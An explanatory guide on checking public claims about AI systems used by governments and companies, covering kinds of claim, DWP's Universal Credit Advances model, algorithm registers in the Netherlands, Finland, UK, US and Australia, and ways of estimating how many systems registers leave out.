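# How to check what governments and companies say their AI systems do

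## Turning a public statement about AI into claims that can be tested

Governments and companies make public statements about their AI systems, such as that a benefits office uses a model to catch fraud, that a chatbot resolves most complaints, or that a doctor reads every scan the software has marked. Checking such a statement means finding out whether it is true of the deployed system, rather than one that was planned, piloted or retired. The work draws on auditing, journalism, statistics and computer security. It starts with careful reading, because a single sentence about AI often makes several claims, and some sentences make no definite claim.

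Some public bodies describe the algorithms they use in a public list called an algorithm register. Amsterdam and Helsinki run city registers, and the UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central departments to use it. Ministers also answer questions about AI in parliament. Companies describe their AI in investor filings and advertising, and those that build the most capable general-purpose models also do so in public safety reports. An outsider who wants more than a public body has disclosed can send it a freedom-of-information (FOI) request, a legal demand for records it holds.

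Any of these statements may overstate or understate what a system does. A seller gains by claiming more AI, or better AI, than it has, which critics call AI washing. Governments oversell too. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists hype among the barriers to digital government and gives as its example "a supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving". An agency that uses AI on people who can complain, sue or call a newspaper has reason to claim less. It may also have a legitimate reason to withhold details. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, has told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters. Campaigners are more critical, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions'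 Rights at Risk* describes officials fighting "to keep details out of public view". Many other false statements are unintentional, as when a press office works from last year's briefing.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early call for verifiable claims, which it defines as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". It says that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. One of its examples is a promise to follow specified data-use protocols, which an auditor could compare with the logs. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is much harder to hold anyone to. The paper also borrows a practice from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers write down the claim, the evidence and, separately, the argument that connects them. Public statements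 tend to leave out the argument. The paper was written with AI developers in mind, but its approach works just as well for statements by a government body such as a benefits office.

### Five kinds of claim

A claim here is a public statement about an AI system in use that could be true or false. Most claims fall into five kinds. An existence claim is that an organisation uses an AI system, or uses none. A role claim is about the system's part in a decision, especially whether it advises or decides. A performance claim is about how well the system works. A safeguard claim is about what protects people when the system works badly, such as bias tests, appeals or human oversight. Human oversight means that a person reviews what the system produces and can change or stop it. An identity claim is that the system now running is the same one that the organisation described or that somebody tested.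 Organisations seldom state this last kind of claim explicitly.

Many agencies make statements like "The tool helps caseworkers spot fraud, and a human always makes the final decision." That sentence contains at least six claims.

| Kind | Claim inside the sentence | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A tool that flags cases is in live use | Operational logs with no cases in them; a contract that has ended |
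| Role | The tool only points, and nothing happens to a claimant until a person acts | Case histories in which a payment stops after the score and before anyone opens the file |
| Role | A person makes every final decision | One decision with no member of staff behind it |
| Performance | Caseworkers find more fraud with the tool than without it | A comparison in which flagged cases prove fraudulent no more often than cases picked at random |
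| Safeguard | The person can disagree with the tool, and does when it is wrong | Reviewers who approve test cases with known errors; an override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject) near zero despite frequent errors |
| Identity | All of this holds for the version now running | A version number or retraining date that differs from the one in the evaluation |

### The same claims in a real case

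The sentence is invented, but government agencies have made similar statements. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) examines the US tax agency's statement that, in a pilot for suspected fraud, the software assembles the file and a member of staff makes the decision. The best-documented statement is British and concerns DWP's Universal Credit Advances model. The model scores requests for an advance, a repayable sum that people can take while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) quotes a DWP spokesperson as saying, "Real people always make the final call."

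Nobody disputes that the model exists, but its role is less clear. DWP's register entry *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, states that "All payment decisions are made by a human", but later compares the delay on flagged requests with the delay on requests "that are approved automatically". Read literally, the two statements conflict. The most likely explanation is that a person decides every request the model flags, while many of the others are approved without human review. That is a narrower claim, though arguably the one that matters most to claimants, because it would mean that no machine turns anybody down. The model would still help decide who gets paid without a human check.

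The word "final" needs the same care. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), an explanatory graphic, shows payment on hold while a human reviews a high score, so the tool affects the claimant before any person has decided anything. For advances that staff go on to approve, DWP puts the median extra delay at one day, which is short, but a median doesn't show the longest waits. The claim that humans make the final decision can also stay true when everything before that decision changes. When DWP rolled back some of its use of AI against fraud, a spokesperson told the Big Issue that humans had always had the final say.

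The department says the model is "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. This is a proper comparison, which is more than many agencies offer, but the ratio means little without the base rate. If one in a hundred random requests were fraudulent, 97 of every 100 people flagged by a model three times better would have done nothing wrong. DWP also told parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Trendall works that out at under 0.2 per cent of applications a year. Both figures can be right, but someone who had heard only "three times better" would probably have guessed a larger sum.

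DWP counts a flag as correct when a caseworker turns the request down, so the ratio also depends on the judgement of the people the model is meant to help. If they deferred to the model, it would look accurate even if its flags were wrong. DWP has a good safeguard against this. It mixes randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones and does not tell the caseworker the score or that a model made the referral.

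A minister's letter from DWP (2024) explained that staff had no training in assessing AI decisions because AI does not replace their judgement, and the register entry gives required training as "N/A". The lack of training fits the design, since caseworkers are not supposed to know a model is involved, but it also means that the safeguard they provide is a review of the request, not oversight of the model. That oversight falls to the analysts who study the model's results in bulk. In DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), they could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the department's equality questions. They found that the model flagged people in some age groups more often although those flags were less often correct, and wrote that it "is not working as effectively as we would expect". The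 department's overall verdict was "minimal concerns", and it promised to retrain the model.

A performance figure applies to the version of the model that was measured, and retraining creates a new version. The assessment, from July 2025, covers the year to March 2025. The December register entry repeats that year's performance figures and withholds the model's name and version, citing the FOI exemption for law enforcement. Once DWP retrains the model, "3 times more effective" will describe an earlier version, and readers won't be able to tell from the entry. The department has since sent MPs an effectiveness assessment with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Readers of any such document need to know which version was measured.

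### Ranking the evidence

It helps to sort evidence by how much it depends on the organisation being checked. An organisation's own statements, such as a register entry, a minister's answer or an advertisement, depend on it entirely. They are still worth collecting because they commit the organisation to an account that other evidence can contradict. Sometimes the account contradicts itself, as with "approved automatically".

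Documents that an organisation wrote for another purpose deserve more weight, since their writers were not trying to persuade the public about AI. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* says that DWP's annual accounts for 2021–22 gave what the charity believed was the first confirmation that the department was using machine learning to detect fraud. The charity later obtained an internal fairness analysis through an FOI request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In New Zealand, Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, drew on internal documents from the state accident insurer, ACC. They describe a model trained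 to find injured people whose compensation could be "suspended quickly". Staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June. Even so, the organisation chose what to write down, and it often influences what is released.

An inside audit examines a system using its code, data, logs or internal documents. The auditor sees far more than an outsider would, but usually only what the organisation agrees to show. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the Advances model and visited DWP. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the material it saw had assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That material is classified, so readers have to take the word of both bodies. Any conclusion drawn from the evidence also needs an argument, because a model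 with no nationality field can still flag non-UK nationals more often through details correlated with nationality. According to DWP's own figures, this model did flag them more often.

An outside test uses only a system's outputs or its real-world effects. A tester might submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, or compare people who lose payments with those who keep them. The major advantage of this method is that it needs little cooperation from the organisation. It is poorly suited to checking claims about the system's role in a decision, such as a claim that a person reviews every case, because a refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone read the file.

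The most independent evidence is proof that requires no trust in the organisation, such as attestation, in which hardware or software cryptographically signs a statement about which program is running. Attestation can do much to establish which system is in use, but it doesn't answer the questions about caseworkers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits of leading AI companies on a similar scale with four levels. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's representations "largely at face value"; at the highest, hardware checks and surprise inspections would catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

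Evidence that ranks high on this scale is harder to fake, but not necessarily relevant. For the claim that a human always decides, an ordinary case log from a freedom of information request may be more useful than any cryptographic proof.

### Why "we use none" is harder to confirm

A single invoice or log entry can prove that an AI system exists. To confirm that an organisation has none, a checker would have to define what counts as an AI system, then look everywhere one might be.

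DWP's answers to parliament show why definitions and qualifiers matter. In July 2025 an MP asked about errors in "algorithmic fraud detection tools". The minister replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), that this "is not a term we use in DWP", and that the Advances model was the only machine learning model "deployed at scale in live service". Ten days earlier, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also carries, the same minister had mentioned others in development, testing and implementation. In October 2026 another MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that selects claims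 for review. Each answer may be true as qualified ("at scale", "directly", "investigation"), but a reader who misses the qualifiers will think the department made a broader claim than it did.

The "always" in the fraud-tool sentence also makes it a claim of absence, because it means that no decision is made without a human. Sampling can reduce the doubt about this but not remove it. Suppose a checker draws 300 decisions at random and finds none made without a human. At 95 per cent confidence, the true share made without one could still be as high as 1 per cent (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). One per cent of the 1.4 million advances DWP paid in 2024–25 is 14,000.

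A claim that something doesn't exist or didn't happen becomes testable when it has a defined boundary and someone can make a complete count of something that every system inside that boundary would need. For AI companies, that is computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at their second level would still miss undisclosed training runs, whereas auditors with a full account of a company's computing could rule out any above an agreed size. For a benefits office, the count could cover every data feed out of the claims database, every software contract, and every rule that sends a case to a work queue. Auditors could use such a list to refute a statement like "On 22 October 2026, no software score affected which claims our staff reviewed."

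## Reading an entry in an algorithm register

Each entry in an algorithm register is an organisation's own statement about a system it uses. The entry's value as evidence depends on who decided to list the system, who wrote the description and what they were allowed to leave out. The rules on this differ a good deal between registers.

### How an entry comes to be written

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020. Cities Today reported that an entry covered the system's data, how it processed them, the risks, and whether a person oversaw it. The same Finnish company, Saidot, built both registers, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, but the cities had different criteria for what to include. According to The Batch's *Transparency for smart cities*, Amsterdam included software that uses data analysis, statistics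 or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or to give advice. Helsinki also included simpler programs that the public might think of as AI. City departments chose whether to take part.

Helsinki's register began with five systems, and in September 2026 the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* listed only nine: eight chatbots, one of them marked as no longer in use, and the software that moves library books between branches. The city writes that the library software arrived in May 2019 and is "still in the deployment phase", which is probably out of date. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as covering all the AI the city currently uses and being "updated constantly". But a capital city in 2026 very likely uses AI for more than chatbots and library books, so the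 register is probably incomplete.

Amsterdam now publishes its entries in the national register, which the Dutch government opened in December 2022. By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms there, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Each body still finds, classifies and describes its own systems. In Amsterdam, according to a job advert on Jobbird, an officer holds sessions with departments to find their algorithms, helps them apply the measures that each classification requires, makes a last check of high-risk systems and publishes them. This officer is therefore a colleague of the people who run the systems.

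*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes the Dutch form, which has sections on general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Organisations may enter systems not yet in use, but don't have to. They can also leave fields empty. One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, for a system in the category "Impactful algorithms", has "Field not filled in" where the impact assessment belongs.

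The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets explicit rules for which tools need a public record. It covers central departments and those of their agencies that deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Scoring and triage count as significant influence, so a department can't leave out a tool just because a person makes the final decision. Whether a tool is in scope depends on its use rather than its technology. Software that reads handwriting is out of scope in an archive but may be in scope when it digitises application forms, because misreading some people's writing could hurt their chances. Departments don't need to publish a record when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot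 to summarise meetings.

The duty begins when a tool is in pilot, and a department that retires a tool should change its record to "Retired". Spending rules back this up, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports. Police forces are outside the duty, and DSIT's *Response* to an information request lists only two police records. (DSIT is the technology department, which runs the standard.)

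Departments apply the scope test themselves. Under the UK government's guidance for completing the form, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023), each department names a contact who maps its tools. A lead then collects answers from operational staff, data scientists and suppliers. Once they have the information, most teams need three to five hours to write a record. Lawyers, press officers and senior managers may have to clear it before the central ATRS team, which also offers feedback, publishes it on GOV.UK. Nobody in this process is responsible for comparing the record with the running system. Peljto and colleagues criticise registers in general on the same grounds, noting that the body that registers a system is usually the one that uses it and that no rule requires independent verification.

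A department may withhold what it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials are supposed to imagine that someone has requested a full internal version of the record, then publish what they would release. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The UK government warns them not to apply the commercial exemption too broadly, and recommends writing "EXEMPT" with a reason where they withhold a whole field. But for most sensitive details, it tells them to answer in broader terms, and they don't have to say that they have done so. A vague answer may therefore mean that officials deliberately left out details or that nobody knew them. A missing record is even harder to interpret, because the tool might be secret or out of scope, or the record might be overdue.

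### Two entries, field by field

The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* is a typical city entry. It describes a system that answers drivers' questions on the city's parking website. DWP's ATRS record for its Universal Credit Advances model describes a system with much higher stakes. The table sorts statements from both.

| Entry and field | Statement | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, non-discrimination | Works in Finnish, Swedish and English; does not correct spelling errors | Yes, by typing in questions |
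| Helsinki, model | Runs on IBM's Watson Assistant from a data centre in Frankfurt | With records: the contract |
| Helsinki, conversation logs | The city removes logs six months after analysing them and making changes | With records: the date of the oldest log |
| Helsinki, performance | Staff evaluate quality continuously and record the share of correct answers | Only reassures, since it gives no figure |
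| Helsinki, risk | Wrong advice could cost a driver money, and the driver can then make a claim | With records: the number of claims and their outcomes |
| Helsinki, security | The supplier has "appropriate security safeguards" | Only reassures |
| DWP, role | A human makes all payment decisions | With records: case logs |
| DWP, performance | About three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk | With records: the counts for both groups |
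| DWP, training | "N/A" | Yes, by asking caseworkers |
| DWP, model name and version | Withheld under the law enforcement exemption | No |

Helsinki's non-discrimination field is the most informative, because the city admits a weakness there that anyone can confirm in a minute. The performance field is much less informative. Its paragraph appears word for word in the City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, which suggests that the author was completing a form rather than describing a particular system. The field is still a useful lead, because if staff record the share of correct answers, somebody has a report with that figure, and a checker can ask for it.

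Headings can also suggest more than the text beneath them describes. Under "Human oversight", Helsinki describes experts who read the parking chatbot's logs and improve its answers afterwards, but nobody reviews an answer before the driver sees it. That is sensible for parking questions, but most people would expect something different from the heading.

With DWP, the existence of the record is itself evidence. Departments must publish one when a tool significantly influences decisions about the public, so DWP has in effect accepted that the Advances model does. (The inference isn't airtight, because departments may also publish records voluntarily.)

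Comparing two organisations' entries for the same technology can reveal what one of them left out. Amsterdam checks parking with camera cars that read number plates. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Tax enforcement parking enforcement*, the city rates the system "a low risk", names a misread plate as the main danger, and says that inspectors look at the footage for special situations such as loading. It left the "Considerations" field blank. In the same field of its own camera car entry, another body wrote that the camera cannot read disabled parking cards and so wrongly flags the cars of people who display them.

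DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the same fault, with fines going to drivers who were loading or who displayed a disabled permit. IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines* puts the total in its title. That total isn't specific to Amsterdam, so it doesn't prove that the city's inspectors miss these cases. But it suggests that "low risk" is an opinion somebody should check, for instance by asking how many fines the city has cancelled and why. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register helps by listing a data protection impact assessment and linking to documents that the city has released about the system. Links like these are often the most useful part of an entry for a checker, but they can also give little information. In another Amsterdam entry in the register, the city fills the fields on human intervention and risk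 by referring readers to other entries.

### Three years of the US inventories

A register entry may not show what earlier versions of it said. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes an inventory of federal AI uses, compiled from agencies' answers to a questionnaire. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed individual uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases and found that each release in effect erased and wrote over the one before.

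The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. News reports said that federal AI uses had more than doubled in 2025, but the files show a rise of 69 per cent. The journalists may have started from an earlier count for 2024.

Linking the entries was difficult because the 2024 file had no identifiers and 704 entries in the 2025 file also lacked them. The researchers first paired entries with identical identifiers or titles, or where one title began with the other. They then scored the remaining pairs for similarity of title, description and office, and used a standard matching algorithm to propose the best match for each entry. One author reviewed the high-scoring proposals by hand. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" counted as the same system, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not. This produced 1,332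 matches between 2024 and 2025, and 150 uses that the researchers could follow through all three years. They found no 2025 match for more than a third of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have dropped those systems or only renamed them.

They compared an agency's answers only on questions it had to answer in both years, because otherwise a change in the rules would have looked like concealment.

The form grew from 10 fields to 62, then shrank to 36. In 2024 it asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affect people's rights or safety. That was probably the most useful question on the form for checking a claim that a person always decides. OMB dropped it in 2025, along with a question on whether documentation was available for review. The 2025 form asked about operator training, but only for high-impact systems in use, and agencies reported having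 established it for only 18.1 per cent of those. OMB also moved common commercial products into a separate file with one answer per agency. In that file 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no information on what data it handled or who oversaw it.

An agency's classification of each use decided which of the remaining questions it had to answer. In 2024 agencies labelled uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither, and in 2025 a single "high-impact" category replaced the first three. Of 272 matched uses with one of those first three labels in 2024, 228 became high-impact. Agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the other 44, about one in six. They classified 16 of these as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification, and 28 as "not high-impact", which does not. They gave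 no reason for 18 of the 28.

Written justifications were often not much better. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" category: the tool "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" with a significant effect. This wording simply negates the official definition. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department had described in identical words the year before, when it called the tool rights-impacting. The department's Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but its Bureau of Prisons did not. Some of the 44 changes may have corrected labels that were too cautious in 2024, but readers would need a recorded reason to tell.

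Answers also disappeared from entries whose classification still required them. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results and social history. It also named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs, and stated that the system used no personally identifiable information. In 2025 it left all three answers blank. VA had answered the question on personal information for nearly all its 2024 entries, but in 2025 it left that question blank for all 159 entries that required an answer. The Justice Department, by contrast, answered questions that it had skipped the year before. Across four questions, one agency supplied 89 per cent of the answers that appeared and another accounted for 84 per cent of those that disappeared, so the quality of an entry depended more on how the agency handled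 its paperwork than on the system.

Some rewrites changed the substance of an entry. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks and said that people had an established way to contest a result. In 2025 it listed only false positives and said that the law ruled out an appeal. It didn't explain either change. It retired the system in July 2026.

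The study covers only what agencies wrote, not what they did, and only 26 matched uses had to answer the questions on impact assessment and appeals in both years. It also found improvements, with agencies leaving fewer required questions blank overall and the share of entries that named an AI technique rising from 44.4 to 99.3 per cent. The most important finding for checkers is that the latest file doesn't show why an answer has disappeared. OMB may have removed the question, the agency may have reclassified the use, somebody may have left the field empty, or the system may have changed. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changed questions, a reason for every reclassification, and different marks for different kinds of blank.

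### Comparing versions of a statement

Until registers keep their own history, someone else has to save the old versions. For British pages, GovDiff's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2025) shows word by word how the government edited one GOV.UK page, and a checker could compare two saved copies of an ATRS record in the same way. Australia has a more complete archive. Its federal agencies have each had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025, and Swift's *APS AI Tracker* (2025) archives these statements. According to its *About this tracker* page, a program visits each statement daily, saves a copy and records any change. The tracker covered 112 statements by June 2026, but it began on 11 November 2025, so it is missing the first nine months of edits.

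Such an archive can reveal changes in what an agency says about its AI use, as it did for the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates both privacy and freedom of information. In June 2026 the office said that it "does not currently use AI for any of its regulatory, operational, or administrative functions", according to the statement preserved in APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. On 23 October the tracker recorded a rewrite. The OAIC now says that it uses AI to support administration, productivity and service delivery. It adds that its uses "may include" summarising information and sorting data for regulatory cases, and that AI does not make statutory or administrative decisions.

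A comparison like this should start with what was removed. The office dropped both the denial and a promise to conduct thorough risk assessments if it adopted AI. It added a governance board, mandatory training and a register of approved uses. The words "may include" also matter, because an office can write them without confirming that any particular use exists.

The next step is to look for events between the two dates. The OAIC's *Instrument of Appointment Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* makes a senior manager accountable for "driving adoption and engagement with AI". The OAIC page carrying it is dated 3 June 2026, more than four months before the statement changed. This doesn't prove the old statement was false, because a government-wide plan called for these appointments and an office can appoint someone to introduce AI before it has any. But a checker could ask the office when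 it approved the first entry in its internal register. If that was before 22 October, the public statement had been out of date since at least then.

Automatic tracking still needs human readers. In APS AI Tracker, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, summarises each change, so a careful reader will also read the changed text. The software also separates trivial edits from important ones, and it can dismiss a useful edit as trivial. For example, the tracker labelled as noise a saved version that contained a menu link to the June appointment.

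According to the same tracker, the OAIC's new statement contains all eight elements that the Australian standard requires, but it names no specific product or system. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair had already recommended revising the standard so that agencies cannot formally comply while telling readers nothing meaningful. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found that agencies vary substantially in how much they disclose about their practices.

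### Whether registers inform anyone

Supporters expected registers to build trust. Das and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi's early essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020) for the view that registers could help make AI a transparent and trustworthy public service. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, presents the more practical British case for registers. It cites scandals such as the 2020 exam-grading algorithm and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false welfare debts, and argues that secrecy made many such controversies worse and that earlier publication could have reduced some of the harm. That is plausible, but a register entry would have helped only if it had described the faulty calculation and somebody had read it in time.

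Direct evidence that records build trust is hard to find. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports an evaluation in March 2026 of how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. It says the evaluation "provided insights" but gives no results. It describes an analysis of published records, which can show whether they are clear and complete. The researchers would have to ask readers whether reading a record made them trust the government more.

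*Dutch Comfort*, an article by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen about Amsterdam and Helsinki, makes the best-known case against registers. Peljto and colleagues quote its description of the registers' contents as "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI", with welfare fraud detection and predictive policing left out. Cath and Jansen called the likely result "ethics theater", a visible measure that gives a false sense of oversight. Their description of the contents fits Helsinki's nine systems very well, but it fits the larger registers less well today. DWP's record covers welfare fraud, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page includes a system that coordinates work across safety and social care. The criticism of scope is therefore partly out of date, but the complaint about false reassurance holds up better, given entries like "low risk".

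Peljto and colleagues tested two German platforms against a checklist drawn from a proposal for a national register, and found gaps, especially in information about training data and risk assessment. In May 2026, only two-thirds of the systems listed on one platform were operational. This test is somewhat harsh, because neither platform works as a comprehensive public register and Germany has no federal one. But a comparison across 72 countries found similar gaps, with registers rarely including questions about appeals, risks or external evaluation.

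In Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Dutch register, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, regulators and campaign groups said the entries were of limited use. Only 5 per cent included a fundamental rights assessment. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) reached a similar view after checking the ten largest municipalities, and had to file information requests to get their impact assessments. Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the form had a benefit outsiders don't see, because it made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing the risks.

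This evidence suggests that registers help the officials who write them more than they help the general public. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that a register meant to hold government to account should be written for intermediaries, the journalists, regulators and campaigners who can interpret entries for everyone else. These readers can use even a dull entry if it contains a supplier's name, a figure with its comparison group or a link to an impact assessment. Polished writing doesn't make up for leaving all of these out, and an entry is also of little use to them if it replaced a better version without any record of the change.

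## Estimating how many systems a register leaves out

A checker can't find a system that was never entered in a register by reading the register closely. To estimate how many systems are missing, the checker needs some other count of what is in use, such as an official census. Without a census, a checker can take systems known from elsewhere and see how many are in the register, or can estimate the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. All of these methods depend on deciding which systems ought to be in the register, and many disputes about missing entries are really about that decision.

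### The Dutch census

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the independent body that audits Dutch central government, asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433. Only 5 per cent of these, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register.

No law required the organisations to register anything, so the 95 per cent figure does not measure how often they broke the rules. A year later, the interior ministry, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), told parliament that it still didn't think the time was right for such a law. Departments had promised to register the high-risk AI systems they were using, but their deadline was the end of 2025, more than a year after the Court's count.

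Many of the 433 systems were also not in regular use. Organisations described 167 as experimental and had terminated another 141, which leaves 125. About two-thirds of all the systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. If the same was true of the 125, around 42 systems in regular use affected the public directly. The 22 registered systems are 5 per cent of all those the Court counted. They are at most 18 per cent of the systems in regular use and at most about half of those that also directly affected the public, because some of the 22 may not belong to these smaller groups. Only the 5 per cent is the Court's own figure, and the other two are calculated from its totals. The 5 per cent figure therefore greatly exaggerates the problem, but even on the most favourable reading, about half of the most important systems are unregistered.

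The census excluded military and national security systems. The Court has special powers to audit, but its findings rest on what organisations reported about themselves, with in-depth interviews at 11 of them, according to its presentation of the study, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). An office that has forgotten about a system, or doesn't think of it as AI, will probably leave it out of both the register and its reply to the auditors, so 433 is more likely to be too low than too high.

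The risk labels were even less reliable. Organisations classed most of their systems as minimal risk, and the Court concluded that they had an incentive to do so. One organisation told the auditors that its labels were provisional and that "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". A label that is too low can remove a system from the group that departments promised to register, so nobody counts it as missing.

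The number of entries in the register is also a poor guide to its coverage because some entries are for algorithms outside the categories that bodies should list. Dutch bodies sort their entries into high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms, and algorithms that they publish for other reasons. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) listed two, ten and nine, respectively. The nine in the last category show that the ministry was open about those systems, but not that it had listed everything it should.

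A better measure compares the number of systems an organisation says qualify with the number it has published, and letters to the Dutch parliament sometimes give both figures. The prime minister's department (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken) completed an inventory in 2024, assessed each algorithm's impact, found one that qualified and published it, so by its own account its part of the register is complete. The social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) reported that one agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, had 16 impactful algorithms, five of them still unpublished. The ministry's letter a year earlier gave a total of 25. The total fell partly because the agency stopped providing a service, so the number of systems that should be listed can change considerably within a year.

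### The later Dutch audit

The interior ministry also asked central government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports the results, which the government published on 23 October 2026. The auditors examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order, but the impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of entries. Organisations listed almost only advantages under "Considerations". Outsiders would not be able to follow a third of the entries.

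These findings are about incomplete entries. The auditors started from systems already in the register, and a sample of existing entries can't show how many systems have no entry. But they did find where many of the missing systems are likely to be. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms bought from suppliers, and two of them called this a blind spot. It also wasn't always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it, so each could reasonably have left the job to the other. A checker with limited time should probably start with purchased software.

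### Looking for known systems

Most countries have neither a census nor a compulsory register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists that agencies could choose to contribute to.

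Britain's ATRS is mandatory for central departments, but nobody knows how much of government AI it covers. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government maintained a register of AI systems, and the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the ATRS (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days later he was asked how many AI tools were in live use. He gave no number and said there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, separate entry with the same title).

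Murray added that, under the spending rules that back up the standard, a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool within scope. This gives officials some power over new projects, but presumably much less over a tool that a department paid for years ago or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software already in use.

The number of ATRS records has risen quickly. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records that May, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Das and Guha collected 133 in the summer of 2026. This is progress, but departments were also adopting more tools over the same period, so the share with a record could have risen or fallen. In May 2025 the ATRS team aimed to complete publication for the organisations in scope over the next year,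 but nine months later the minister was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout".

A checker can use late records to measure how incomplete the register used to be, by looking up when each newly listed tool went into use. Any tool already running at the time of an earlier count was missing from that count. DWP's Universal Credit Advances model, for example, had no record until December 2025 but was already running in May 2025, when the repository held 59 records. Repeating this check for the 70 or so records added since then would give a minimum number of tools missing in May 2025. The true number could be higher, because some tools running then may still have no record.

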